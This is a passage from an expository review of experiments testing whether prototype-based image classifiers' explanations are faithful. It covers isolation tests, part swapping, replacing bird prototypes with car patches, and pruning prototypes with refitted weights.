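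A badly placed box can make a network seem biased when it is not. In one example, the enlarged grid suggests that ProtoTree is comparing two tree branches, while the other maps show that the bird contributes as well. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. By this measure, 51.9 per cent of ProtoTree's test patches showed background with the enlarged grid, but only 0.5 per cent did with PRP. The PRP result shows that the network does not ignore the bird in half of its comparisons. The background could still have influenced the network, because a patch that was up to 95 per cent background was not counted as background.

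For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the two figures were 8.8 and 8.0 per cent, so a better map made little difference. With VGG19 they were 23.3 and 16.6 per cent, which suggests that some of the apparent reliance on the background was real.

One of their results suggests that leakage, where evidence credited to one region came from others, may be smaller than the receptive fields allow. They took the photographs that supplied ProtoPNet's prototypes and blackened the pixels that PRP ranked highest. The score fell by 80 per cent before 2 per cent of the photograph was black. With VGG19, or with ProtoTree, the same fall required blackening about 7 per cent. So most of a score may depend on a small area, even though the whole photograph can affect it.

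However, ProtoPNet's formula exaggerates this effect. A prototype matches its own source photograph perfectly, and the logarithm is steepest near a perfect match. With the constant from the earlier worked example, a squared distance of only 0.2 cuts the score by 81 per cent, from 9.21 to 1.79. A slight disturbance of the vector can therefore look as if it removed most of the evidence.

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so an experimenter can't remove a region, only cover it, for example by blackening it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that the replacement pixels are still input and can push the network towards particular answers. This is why Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped at 2 per cent.

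A vision transformer doesn't have this limitation, because an experimenter can leave out some of the patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked pictures that a convolutional network misclassified but that transformers classified correctly when the masked patches were left out. The most informative recent experiments use transformers for this reason.

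### What a transformer stores at each patch

*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures the extent to which attention mixes information about the whole object into the vectors for one part. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which something stands for a thing associated with it, as "the crown" stands for the monarchy.

They used transformers that other groups had trained, without training them further. For each part of a bird, such as the head or the wing, they averaged the vectors of the patches covering it. They then trained a linear classifier to predict features of the bird from that average, including features of other parts. If the head's vectors contained information only about the head, the classifier should use them to predict the colour of the beak well and the colour of the wing badly.

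A bird with a black head often has black wings, so a vector for the head may predict the wing's color even if it contains no information from the wing. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed the vectors in two ways. In late masking, the transformer processes the whole photograph before the researchers pick out the part. In early masking, the part's patches can't exchange information with the rest of the photograph at any layer, so the results show how well the head predicts the wing through real correlations alone.

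They scored the predictions from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score for the wrong parts from the score for the right part. With DINOv3, a widely used transformer, this gap on birds was 0.019 with late masking and 0.070 with early masking. On photographs of faces, it was 0.036 with late masking and 0.266 with early masking. For every transformer they could test both ways, the gap with early masking was larger, at 1.2 to 3.7 times the gap with late masking on birds and about 4 to 15 times on faces.

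Leakage is harder to detect in the bird photographs than in the face photographs, because bird parts predict each other fairly well even without it. Whether someone is wearing a hat is a poor predictor of whether they are smiling, so when the vectors for one part of a face predict the features of another, the information has probably leaked.

Chest X-rays needed a different measure, because the same disease can appear in different places. Aniraj and colleagues found the part that most strongly predicted each finding and counted a pass if it overlapped at all with the area that radiologists had marked. A transformer trained on chest X-rays passed 53 per cent of the time with late masking and 62 per cent with early masking. Early masking did better on collapsed lungs (90 per cent, against 40 for late masking) but worse on lung lesions (36 per cent, against 43). Although the check was easy,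 the late-masked version failed it almost half the time.

They also trained a network that first selects the parts and then processes each one alone. This roughly doubled the computation but raised the pass rate on X-rays from 58 to 76 per cent. When they used soft boundaries that let a little information cross between parts, the rate fell to 28 per cent.

Aniraj and colleagues showed that a part's vectors contain information about the rest of the object, but a classifier built on those vectors might not use that information. They did not test prototype networks.

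### Processing each region alone

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested whether existing networks depend on this information. Its isolation test sends each region credited by a trained transformer's explanation through the network with all other patches left out, then combines the results with the network's usual rule. If each region's evidence really came from that region, accuracy should hardly change.

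Tomczyk and colleagues tested six networks that explain their answers in terms of image regions. One was ProtoPNet with a small transformer in place of its usual convolutional backbone. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT are prototype networks designed for transformers. PDiscoFormer divides the object into parts without using part labels, and a network by Zhu and colleagues builds prototypes of parts from the vectors of a large pretrained transformer. The sixth, SOP, already processes groups of patches separately. The table gives accuracy on the 200 bird species, where guessing would score 0.5 per cent. For the last column, Tomczyk and colleagues retrained each network's last four layers and final classifier with the regions isolated.

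| Network | Accuracy as designed (%) | Regions isolated (%) | Retrained in isolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

Five of the six networks lost at least 32 percentage points, and ProtoViT fell almost to the level of guessing. SOP lost only 5 points and improved with retraining, so the test doesn't harm every network. But SOP's groups of patches overlap almost completely, so its explanation barely separates one region from another.

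The test gave similar results for aircraft and cars. On eight more image collections, ProtoViT's accuracy fell to between 0.2 and 10.6 per cent. Other networks' results varied more. PDiscoFormer lost less than 2 percentage points on flowers but 57 on dogs.

ProtoPNet's regions together cover the entire photograph, so the isolated network still receives every pixel. Tomczyk and colleagues merged these regions into larger ones and measured the accuracy again, using a slightly better saved copy of the network. With a single region, accuracy was 83.5 per cent, the same as normal. It fell to 79.4 per cent with two regions, 72.9 per cent with three and 59.1 per cent with five. The loss therefore came from splitting the photograph into regions that the network processed separately.

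### Are the isolated regions just unfamiliar?

These networks learned from whole photographs, and a lone wing is unlike anything in their training. They might therefore fail on fragments even if their scores on whole photographs depended on the right parts of the image.

Some controls rule out the simpler possibility that the procedure itself damages the network. Sending the whole photograph through as one isolated region gave the usual accuracy for most networks and lowered PDiscoFormer's by only 1.2 points. Blocking attention between regions, without removing any patches, gave the same results as removing them. But the steady fall in accuracy as the number of regions grows fits either explanation, since smaller fragments are also less familiar. Another control also fits both. Tomczyk and colleagues cut the photograph into five compact pieces unrelated to ProtoPNet's own regions, and accuracy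 fell to 57.5 per cent, about as low as with five merged regions.

Retraining is a better test because it lets a network get used to fragments. PDiscoFormer recovered 29 of the 33 points it had lost, and Zhu and colleagues' network recovered 24 of 33. ProtoPNet recovered only 12 of 40, ProtoPFormer 7 of 48 and ProtoViT 15 of 82. For these last three, unfamiliarity explains at most a small part of the loss, unless the retraining was too shallow.

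Tomczyk and colleagues retrained all twelve layers of one network, Zhu and colleagues', to check whether they had retrained too few layers. After 30 passes through the data, accuracy was 76.8 per cent, lower than the 80.3 per cent from retraining four layers, because the network began to memorise the training photographs. They didn't repeat the test with the three networks that had recovered least.

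PDiscoFormer's recovery is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, retraining can improve a network in ways unrelated to fragments. On aircraft, PDiscoFormer scored 50.6 per cent as designed and 84.7 per cent after retraining in isolation, because its original training had left the backbone unchanged. Second, and more importantly, retraining produces a different network. Its accuracy shows that the regions contain enough information to identify the bird, but the original network may still have relied on information from elsewhere.

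ProtoViT's collapse could also be due to the small size of the regions in its explanation. Its prototypes match small groups of patches, and the regions cover only 16 per cent of the photograph on average. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore reran the test with larger regions, each covering a substantial part of the bird. They also tested the released version of ProtoViT, which its developers had trained on photographs cropped around the bird.

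| ProtoViT version | Accuracy as designed (%) | Own regions, retrained (%) | Larger regions, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 82.5 | 15.4 | 44.8 |
| Cropped photographs | 86.6 | 19.9 | 68.6 |

Accuracy was much higher with larger regions, so the fall to 0.7 per cent overstates how much ProtoViT depends on mixing between parts of the bird. But even with larger regions and retraining, the two versions remained 38 and 18 points below their normal accuracy. When the network received all the original regions together, so that information could pass freely between them, it identified only 22.3 per cent of the birds, which means the regions shown to a user are not enough to account for the answer.

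Unfamiliarity therefore explains part of the losses, and perhaps most of them for some networks, but not all. Tomczyk and colleagues warn that the size of a loss "should not be read as the share of the decision that leaks". The test shows that leakage affects these networks, but not how much. It also can't be run on the original ProtoPNet, because its convolutional backbone can't leave patches out.

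Tomczyk and colleagues gave Zhu and colleagues' network a larger backbone and tested it on 300 photographs. The network identified the species correctly 9.3 per cent of the time when given only the patches it labels as bird, and 90.0 per cent of the time when given only those it labels as background. With the smaller backbone, the figures were 88.3 and 2.7 per cent. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the larger network attributes evidence from the background to the bird. It may instead label some of the bird as background, since it uses its own prototypes to separate the two. Either way, the explanation points to the wrong patches, even though the larger backbone raised accuracy slightly, from 89.2 to 89.5 per cent.

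### Erasing a part and checking its evidence

Tomczyk and colleagues also tested the network on 200 whole bird photographs with one region covered. They covered the region in three ways: with the average colour, a heavy blur and random noise. They then ran the network normally and measured how much evidence it still assigned to that region.

They then tested whether an explanation predicts what happens when a part is removed. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the contribution the explanation assigns to each part and the actual effect of removing that part on the decision. It would be 1 if contributions and effects ranked the parts in the same order, and about 0 if there were no connection.

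| Network | Evidence left, average colour (%) | Evidence left, blur (%) | Evidence left, noise (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.7 | 86.6 | 75.9 | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 83.7 | 86.0 | 61.6 | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 87.5 | 76.5 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 66.0 | 108.4 | 62.5 | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 85.6 | 96.8 | 80.2 | 0.23 |
| SOP | 11.6 | 20.1 | 11.5 | 0.04 |

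Excluding SOP, between 62 and 108 per cent of the evidence remained. A figure above 100 means the network assigned more evidence to a part after it was blurred than before. If an explanation attributes a fifth of the evidence to a bird's wing, and the wing still supplies most of that fifth after being painted over, the explanation is wrong about where the evidence came from.

Some of the evidence that remains after a region is erased or blurred may not have leaked from elsewhere in the image. The network also processes the paint that covers a region, and a blurred wing keeps its colours. Similarity scores may also have a high baseline that almost any patch would receive. In ProtoViT, erasing a region left about 80 per cent of its evidence, but erasing all the other explained regions changed that evidence by only about 10 per cent. The test can't show whether the remaining evidence came from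 the large area outside every explained region or from the baseline.

The rank correlation is less open to this objection, because a baseline shared by every part would not change their order. If each part's evidence came only from that part, removing it would take away only its own contribution, so the claimed contributions should closely match the effects of removal. None of the six networks had a correlation above 0.34. SOP retained little evidence but had the lowest correlation, probably because removing one of its overlapping groups also removes most of the others.

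Tomczyk and colleagues compared two versions of their own network, IsoPartFormer. The correlation was 0.90 when the network processed each part alone and 0.31 when they trained it with full attention on the same parts, which suggests that attention between parts is the main cause.

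## Networks that judge each part of the image alone

Several groups have responded to leakage by building networks in which a region's score can depend only on that region's own pixels. Some limit the image area that can affect each position in a convolutional network. Others divide the image into pieces before the backbone processes it.

### Smaller receptive fields

In their pixel-grounded networks, Carmichael and colleagues keep receptive fields small by cutting the backbone off at an intermediate layer and attaching the prototypes there. They calculate exactly which pixels can affect each grid position. To draw a heat map, they give each position's score to every pixel in its receptive field and keep the highest score where fields overlap. The highlighted area then contains every pixel that could have affected the best match.

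The last layer is also simpler. It scores each species by adding up that species' own ten similarity scores, instead of taking a weighted sum of all 2,000. An explanation of why the model chose one species over another would still need to show both totals.

The table shows accuracy on uncropped bird photographs for three related backbones, each cut at two depths. The share seen is the average fraction of the photograph that can affect one grid position.

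| Backbone | Share seen, early cut (%) | Accuracy (%) | Share seen, later cut (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 9.7 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 78.1 |
| VGG16 | 15.7 | 76.4 | 52.5 | 79.8 |
| VGG19 | 22.8 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 80.1 |

Cutting the backbones short lowered each one's accuracy by about three percentage points. Some of that loss may come from having fewer layers rather than smaller receptive fields. The most accurate pixel-grounded network reached 81.8 per cent, but its receptive fields cover the whole photograph, so it doesn't judge any part of the image alone.

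Carmichael and colleagues tested their heat maps by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in order of their rank in the map. A prototype's score returned to its original value after 13 per cent of the pixels were restored with the early-cut VGG13, compared with 84 per cent with ProtoPNet's enlarged grid.

Proto-BagNets, introduced in *This actually looks like that*, have much smaller receptive fields. Each covers 33 by 33 pixels, less than half of 1 per cent of a retinal scan in the experiment. The task was to detect drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina. The network has five prototypes for healthy scans and five for diseased ones. Because drusen can be scattered, it averages each prototype's five best matches instead of using only the best one.

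On 498 test scans, the Proto-BagNet was 96.8 per cent accurate and a ProtoPNet 99.8 per cent. Judging from the reported rates, the Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 diseased scans and the ProtoPNet missed one. The small receptive field probably explains little of this gap, because a similar network without prototypes scored 98.8 per cent. The developers say that some of their other changes can reduce accuracy, such as a training penalty that forces prototypes to differ.

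They also covered everything in each scan except the squares that best matched the prototypes, and the network separated healthy from diseased scans almost exactly as well as before. The design makes this result likely, since the scores depend only on those squares and could change only if the covering created a better match elsewhere. In a more informative test, they covered the squares that matched a disease prototype, and the predicted probability of drusen on diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average.

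### Dividing the image before encoding it

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, found that judging small squares separately can be enough to detect findings on chest X-rays, even though an enlarged heart, unlike drusen, does not fit inside one square. They divided each X-ray into 64 squares, ran the same network on each one and averaged the results. The method uses no prototypes, but the experiment isolates the effect of dividing the image because they also trained the same network on whole X-rays with the same data and settings. They measured how often each network ranked an X-ray with a given finding above one without it. Across 14 findings, including enlarged hearts, the score was 0.907 with squares and 0.908 with whole X-rays.

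In 48.5 per cent of cases, the point with the most evidence for a finding fell inside the area radiologists marked. The figure was 37.6 per cent for Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, applied to the whole-image network. Judging each square alone showed which square the evidence came from, but the strongest evidence was outside the marked area more than half the time. The squares may be too coarse, or the network may rely on signs that merely accompany the disease.

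A fixed grid also cuts through heads and wings. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate model, SAM2, to outline objects and their parts. It cuts out a rectangle around each outline, enlarges it and runs each rectangle through the backbone separately. This produces one vector per rectangle, which the network compares with its prototypes.

ProtoMask identified 73.0 per cent of the birds. ProtoPNet, with the same backbone and training routine, identified 63.5 per cent on whole photographs and 68.6 per cent on photographs cropped around the bird. The difference doesn't show that isolating regions improves accuracy, because ProtoMask also receives each region enlarged, and some rectangles contain most of the bird. All of these scores are low because the routine was not tuned for any of the networks.

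ProtoMask's main weakness is that the outlines vary between photographs. Only about 6 per cent of its prototypes consistently matched the same part of the bird, compared with 47 to 64 per cent for ProtoPNet. A user can see which rectangle produced a score, but the network may be comparing a head in one photograph with most of a bird in another.

A transformer lets a network choose the regions itself. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) uses one transformer to select the patches that show the object and a second to classify the object from those patches alone. The second can't use the surroundings, which the first needs to find the object. When the researchers replaced backgrounds typical of an object's class with random ones, accuracy fell from 93.5 to 91.1 per cent, compared with a fall from 93.1 to 87.1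 per cent for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

The second transformer still processes all the selected patches together, so information can pass between the patches showing a bird's head and those showing its wing. Aniraj and colleagues also note that in earlier two-stage designs, the selection itself can encode the answer. If the first stage always selected a round region for one species and a long one for another, the second could identify the species from the region's outline.

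### How IsoPartFormer works

Tomczyk and colleagues built IsoPartFormer alongside their isolation test. The network processes each part of the object separately and is designed to find the same parts in every photograph. It computes a class score in four steps.

**Finding the parts.** A transformer trained on unlabelled images turns each patch of the photograph into a vector. The software uses these vectors to separate the object from the background and crop the photograph around it. It then groups the object's patches into up to six parts by assigning each patch to the nearest of six learned centres. Training uses species labels but no labels for heads or wings, and rewards divisions that help tell species apart. Training also divides the six parts into 16 smaller ones, which makes the divisions follow the birds' anatomy more closely, but the classifier uses only the six.

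A 40-layer transformer encodes each part using only that part's patches. The software shifts the patches' coordinates to centre the part on the grid, wherever it was in the photograph. The average of the output vectors represents the part. Tomczyk and colleagues train only the last four layers, using isolated parts.

The network can also use pairs of parts as evidence, since some species may be easier to recognise from two parts together. For each pair, it takes the two parts' vectors from just before the last four layers and runs both sets through those layers together. The result counts as evidence from the pair and doesn't change the score of either part. Six parts make 15 pairs. In a version whose transformer had no further training, adding pairs raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where the parts alone were most ambiguous.

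Tomczyk and colleagues then stopped the two parts in each pair from exchanging information, and accuracy on birds stayed at 91.8 per cent. The benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the combined appearance of two parts with a prototype, not from the transformer passing information between them.

**Summing the terms.** Each species has a learned prototype for every part and every pair. A part adds the following to the species' score:

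contribution = s × w × (cos − 1)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the part's vector and the prototype, which is 1 when they point the same way. The weight w is the part's share of the object's area, and s is a learned constant. A perfect match leaves the score unchanged, and a weaker match lowers it. The formula for pairs is the same, except that it uses a different constant and equal weights.

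Suppose s is 20 and the head covers a quarter of the bird. A cosine of 0.9 with species A's head prototype contributes −0.5 to A's score, and a cosine of 0.6 with species B's contributes −2.0 to B's, so the head favours A by 1.5. The display shows these differences between the predicted species and the average of the next three, and they add up exactly to the predicted species' lead over that average. A display can include every term because there are at most 21, whereas showing all of ProtoPNet's thousands would be impractical.

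IsoPartFormer has no projection step, so its prototypes are learned vectors rather than stored examples. Its display illustrates each prototype with the most similar parts from training photographs. Overall, 99.2 per cent of the prototypes' five nearest parts come from the right species.

### Removing and swapping parts

In the explanation, each part's claimed contribution is its own term plus half of every pair term that includes it. Tomczyk and colleagues compared this contribution with the effect of removing the part's patches, and found a rank correlation of 0.94 on bird photographs. The correlation is below 1 because removing a part deletes its pair terms completely, while the claimed contribution includes only half of each. A formula that accounts for this predicts the effect from the displayed terms with a correlation of 0.9999. The earlier figure of 0.90 was lower because it came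 from painting over parts, and the network still encodes the paint.

They also replaced parts with the same parts from other species. The network classified a Brewer's blackbird with the wing of a red-winged blackbird as a red-winged blackbird. Exchanging the swapped part's term in the original explanation correctly predicted the new answer in all 1,040 swaps that used only the part terms, and 84 per cent of the time for the same network with full attention.

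These tests kept the division into parts fixed. The step that finds the parts uses the whole photograph, so the surroundings can still affect the answer by shifting the parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part and then found the crop and parts again, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. With full attention, it fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

Changing the background exposes the same weakness. Replacing it with one from another photograph changed none of IsoPartFormer's answers when the parts stayed fixed, but changed 21.5 per cent of them when the software located the parts again. With full attention, 18.5 per cent of answers changed when the parts were located again, so the complete isolated system was no better protected against a new background.

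The researchers also tested whether the outlines of the parts reveal the species, by filling every part with the average colour and keeping only its shape and position. IsoPartFormer then identified 0.7 per cent of the birds, barely more than the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing, while the full-attention version identified 37.5 per cent. IsoPartFormer therefore gets almost no usable evidence from the outlines alone.

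### The price in accuracy

The table compares IsoPartFormer with the same network using full attention and with the best of the other explainable networks that Tomczyk and colleagues tested in their original form. The last three rows show results for collections of images of everyday objects.

| Images | IsoPartFormer (%) | Same network, full attention (%) | Best other network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
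| Birds | 91.9 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 91.5 | 94.6 | 91.0 |
| Cars | 93.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| STL-10 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | 93.6 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| ImageNet-S50 | 97.7 | not tested | 98.7 |

IsoPartFormer performs worse than the best leaking network on cars and on all three collections of everyday objects. Tomczyk and colleagues attribute part of the gap on everyday objects to the fact that IsoPartFormer doesn't use the background, which can help to identify a ship or an aircraft.

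The last column makes IsoPartFormer look better than it should, because the other networks used smaller backbones. With the same large backbone, Zhu and colleagues' network beat IsoPartFormer on aircraft (94.1 per cent) and cars (95.2 per cent) but still trailed it on birds.

The full-attention column gives a fairer estimate of how much accuracy is lost by judging each part alone. The loss ranges from 0.7 points on birds to 3.1 on aircraft, though on pets the isolated version was 0.3 points more accurate. Wienholt and colleagues' comparison is similarly direct and shows almost no loss. The figures for Proto-BagNets and ProtoMask are weaker evidence about the effect of isolation, because those designs changed several other things at once.

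Dividing the image into more parts gives a more detailed explanation but can lower accuracy. IsoPartFormer's accuracy on birds was 92.5 per cent with three parts and 90.9 per cent with twelve, since smaller parts contain less information. The network needs about 3.5 times as much computation as one pass through its transformer, mostly to find the object and its parts.

### What happens inside a part

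Once the parts are fixed, isolation guarantees that each part's score depends only on that part's pixels, but it doesn't explain how a transformer with more than a billion internal settings turned those pixels into the score. An isolated network could also learn a hidden cue like the JPEG compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, because compression leaves traces in every region.

The explanation also doesn't show in what way two parts are alike. The training parts nearest to the red-winged blackbird's shoulder prototype show the bird's red patch, so a viewer would assume the match depends on red. The wing swap doesn't test this, because two wings can differ in shape and texture as well as colour. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) also describes how a single prototype can combine throat and head regions of different colours.

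Isolation does make these questions easier to investigate. Nauta and colleagues changed the hue of whole photographs, but with IsoPartFormer an experimenter could recolour only the wing and keep the division into parts fixed. Any change in the wing's term would then have to come from the recolouring.

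## Experiments that change the prototypes

Researchers can test whether displayed prototypes affect a network's answer by replacing, removing or editing them. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes in a bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. The classifier was almost as accurate as before with the larger backbones they tried.

### Replacing birds with cars

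Baniecki and Biecek used ProtoViT, the transformer network whose accuracy fell almost to chance in the isolation test. Each of its prototypes is a group of up to four vectors. The similarity score is the sum of the cosines between these vectors and the matching patch vectors, so the highest possible score is 4. The last layer takes a weighted sum of these scores, as in ProtoPNet.

They first trained the network normally on the 200 bird species. They then ran car photographs through the trained backbone and replaced each prototype with the vector of the car patch most similar to it. Finally, they refitted the last-layer weights to the new scores.

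For comparison, they did the same with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species outside the original 200. They also tried a cruder method, in which they assigned each car photograph to a bird species at random during training and let a prototype match only the cars assigned to its species. The table shows accuracy on bird photographs.

| Backbone | Original prototypes (%) | Nearest patches of other birds (%) | Nearest patches of cars (%) | Cars assigned at random (%) |
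|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 68.6 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 77.1 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 74.5 |

With the nearest car patches, the two larger backbones lost 2.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and the smallest lost 6.7. Car patches did about as well as patches from unfamiliar birds, but the car collection was several times larger and so offered more patches to choose from.

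The explanations no longer made sense. The altered network identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye matched a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype matched black wings in photographs of birds and black doors in those of cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that interpretations such as "this prototype detects black panels" are only guesses about what the network has learned.

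### Why a car can stand in for a bird

The last layer receives only one number per prototype, and no pictures. A prototype is useful if its number tends to be higher for the right species than for the others.

Suppose a wing prototype has a cosine of 0.9 with the wings of its own species and 0.5 with those of other species. The most similar car patch points in a somewhat different direction, so replacing the prototype with it lowers the cosines to 0.6 and 0.4. This halves the gap between the species from 0.4 to 0.2, but doubling the prototype's weight in the last layer restores its original effect on the difference between their totals. With 2,000 prototypes, many of the remaining errors can cancel out.

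A network can also classify accurately with poorly matching prototypes when nobody has tampered with them. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained several part-prototype networks on birds, cars, and seven classes of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. On the seven animal classes, TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy with one prototype per class, even though the prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched. Davoodi and colleagues explain that, to be classified correctly, an image only has to be closer to the prototype of the right class than to those of the other classes, however poor the match.

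### What the substitution proves

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They accept that prototypes can help people visualise and question what a network does, but see no reason to trust these networks more than ordinary ones in high-stakes decisions. On this view, a prototype's picture is an arbitrary label for a direction in latent space, so a picture of a car door could label that direction as well as a picture of a wing.

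On a narrower reading, the experiment shows only that someone with full access to a model can alter it so that its explanations mislead. An ordinary ProtoViT takes each prototype from a bird of the right species, which may be a much closer match than any car. The altered network's explanations are also faithful in one respect, because it does compare birds with car patches. A user who saw a headlight beside a bird's eye would probably notice that something was wrong, though Baniecki and Biecek point out that small patches can be hard to recognise.

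The narrower reading fits the car experiment better, but it doesn't fully justify trusting the pictures. High accuracy is not evidence that a prototype means what its picture suggests, since accuracy stayed high after the switch to pictures that had nothing to do with birds. The TesNet result shows that even an unaltered network can be accurate with poor matches. However, neither result shows how often the bird prototypes in an ordinary network mislead people.

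The prototypes still affect accuracy. When Baniecki and Biecek assigned the cars at random, which left fewer candidate patches for each prototype, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points. The network therefore needs vectors close to the originals, whatever those vectors depict.

This kind of substitution doesn't work on PIP-Net, because its training has no projection step. But Baniecki and Biecek showed with medical images that someone can alter a PIP-Net so that its explanation hides the cue that actually led to an answer.

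### How many prototypes a decision needs

Besides asking people to rate the matches, Davoodi and colleagues tested whether a network's few highest-scoring prototypes are enough to produce its answer. They used the bird photographs and networks with a small convolutional backbone, each at least 70 per cent accurate. For each photograph, they kept only the highest-scoring prototypes, varying the number from one to 100, and checked whether the network still gave its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

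With only its ten highest-scoring prototypes, ProtoPNet gave the same answer as with the full set for most photographs, but ProtoPool did so for only 12 per cent. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool matched its original answer only 39 per cent of the time. Most of its answers therefore depended on the lower-scoring half, and a display of the top ten would omit much of what determined them.

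ProtoPool has only about as many prototypes as species, while ProtoPNet has ten per species. Each ProtoPool prototype counts towards several species, so a single good match does little to narrow down the answer, which depends on the combination of many scores.

The ProtoPNet result doesn't conflict with the much longer lists that Soria and colleagues calculated. Davoodi and colleagues dropped the missing prototypes, while Soria and colleagues used a stricter test that allowed for every score those prototypes might have had.

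Removing prototypes may make a network seem to need them more than it does. Training fitted the last-layer weights to the full set of scores, so the network might do badly with a smaller set even if that set had enough information to identify the bird. To test this, an experimenter has to refit the remaining weights after removing a prototype.

### Removing prototypes and adjusting the rest

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, developed a fast way to do this. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform almost equally well on the same task. Their method keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and looks for every set of last-layer weights that gives nearly the lowest possible error on the training data. Each prototype can count only towards its own class.

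They approximate the error near the best weights, w*, with a standard formula:

error(w) ≈ error(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from w* in different directions. The weights whose error stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on w*. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, and all the sets of weights that do this form a flat slice through the space of weights. If the slice cuts the ellipsoid, the model can keep its error below the limit without that prototype. Otherwise, removing the prototype pushes the error above the limit, however the other weights are adjusted.

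Suppose two prototypes are near-copies and the best weight for each is 1. The error then depends almost entirely on the sum of their weights, so the ellipsoid is long and thin and can include the point where one weight is 0 and the other is 2. In that case, either prototype can be removed if the other's weight doubles. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' networks, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, even though the two were fairly different.

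Researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from networks trained on birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each dataset. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when they used the ellipsoid to adjust the other weights, but fell when they only set the removed prototypes' weights to zero. In a bird network with ten prototypes per species, 100 prototypes would be only 5% of the total, so these tests don't show how many a network could lose before its accuracy dropped.

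In another experiment, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, and the network learned prototypes that relied on the squares. They asked 31 people to find and remove these prototypes, and each person removed about 81 on average. Removing the prototypes lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but by only 0.5 when the network's other weights were also adjusted.

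The first figure shows that the removed prototypes affected the original network's answers. The second shows that the remaining prototypes could do almost all of what the removed ones did. A displayed prototype can therefore contribute to an answer without being necessary for the task, since a nearly identical network might reach the same answer without it. However, Donnelly and colleagues found one prototype in a skin-lesion classifier that they could not remove without a large loss of accuracy.

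### Disrupting prototypes in a language model

Researchers can also test what a single prototype does by intervening on it. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language model that replaces attention with prototypes. These are learned vectors and, unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, don't come from any training example. Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information from earlier words to later ones.

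A word contributes most to the channels whose prototypes its vector matches best. Each channel keeps a running average of these contributions and can give older words less weight. Later words draw on each channel according to how well they match its prototype.

Yordanov and colleagues labelled prototypes by looking at the sentences that activated them most. One in the ninth layer responded to words such as "women" and "girls", and another to words such as "man" and "boy". A third had no clear connection with gender, so they used it as a control. They replaced each in turn with random noise and measured how the probability of the next word changed.

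They began with the sentence that most strongly activated the female prototype, a sentence about inequality in sport, and had another language model write six similar ones. The table shows how the probability of the word "women" changed in the five sentences where it was originally at least 1 per cent. The changes are relative, so −17.8 per cent in the first row means a fall from 3.21 to 2.64 per cent.

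| Subject of the sentence | Probability before (%) | Change, female prototype disrupted (%) | Change, male prototype disrupted (%) | Change, control disrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in sport | 3.21 | −17.8 | +11.5 | +0.7 |
| Science and technology | 4.24 | −3.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Violence and discrimination | 13.54 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Education and leadership | 10.14 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
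| Climate change | 11.87 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

In the first sentence, the female prototype clearly affects the prediction. Disrupting the control barely changed the prediction, so the effect doesn't come from noise in general. But the effect is small in the other sentences, and in two of them disrupting the female prototype made "women" slightly more likely. Yordanov and colleagues chose the first sentence because it activated this prototype more than any other sentence did, so it was the most likely to show an effect.

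They also blocked the prototype's channel, either by stopping words from writing to it or by stopping later words from reading from it, and they describe both methods as removing the whole channel. Yet in the sentence about sport, blocking writes lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6 per cent, while blocking reads raised it by 7.6 per cent. If both methods removed the same channel, they should have had the same effect, so the prototype's exact role remains unclear.

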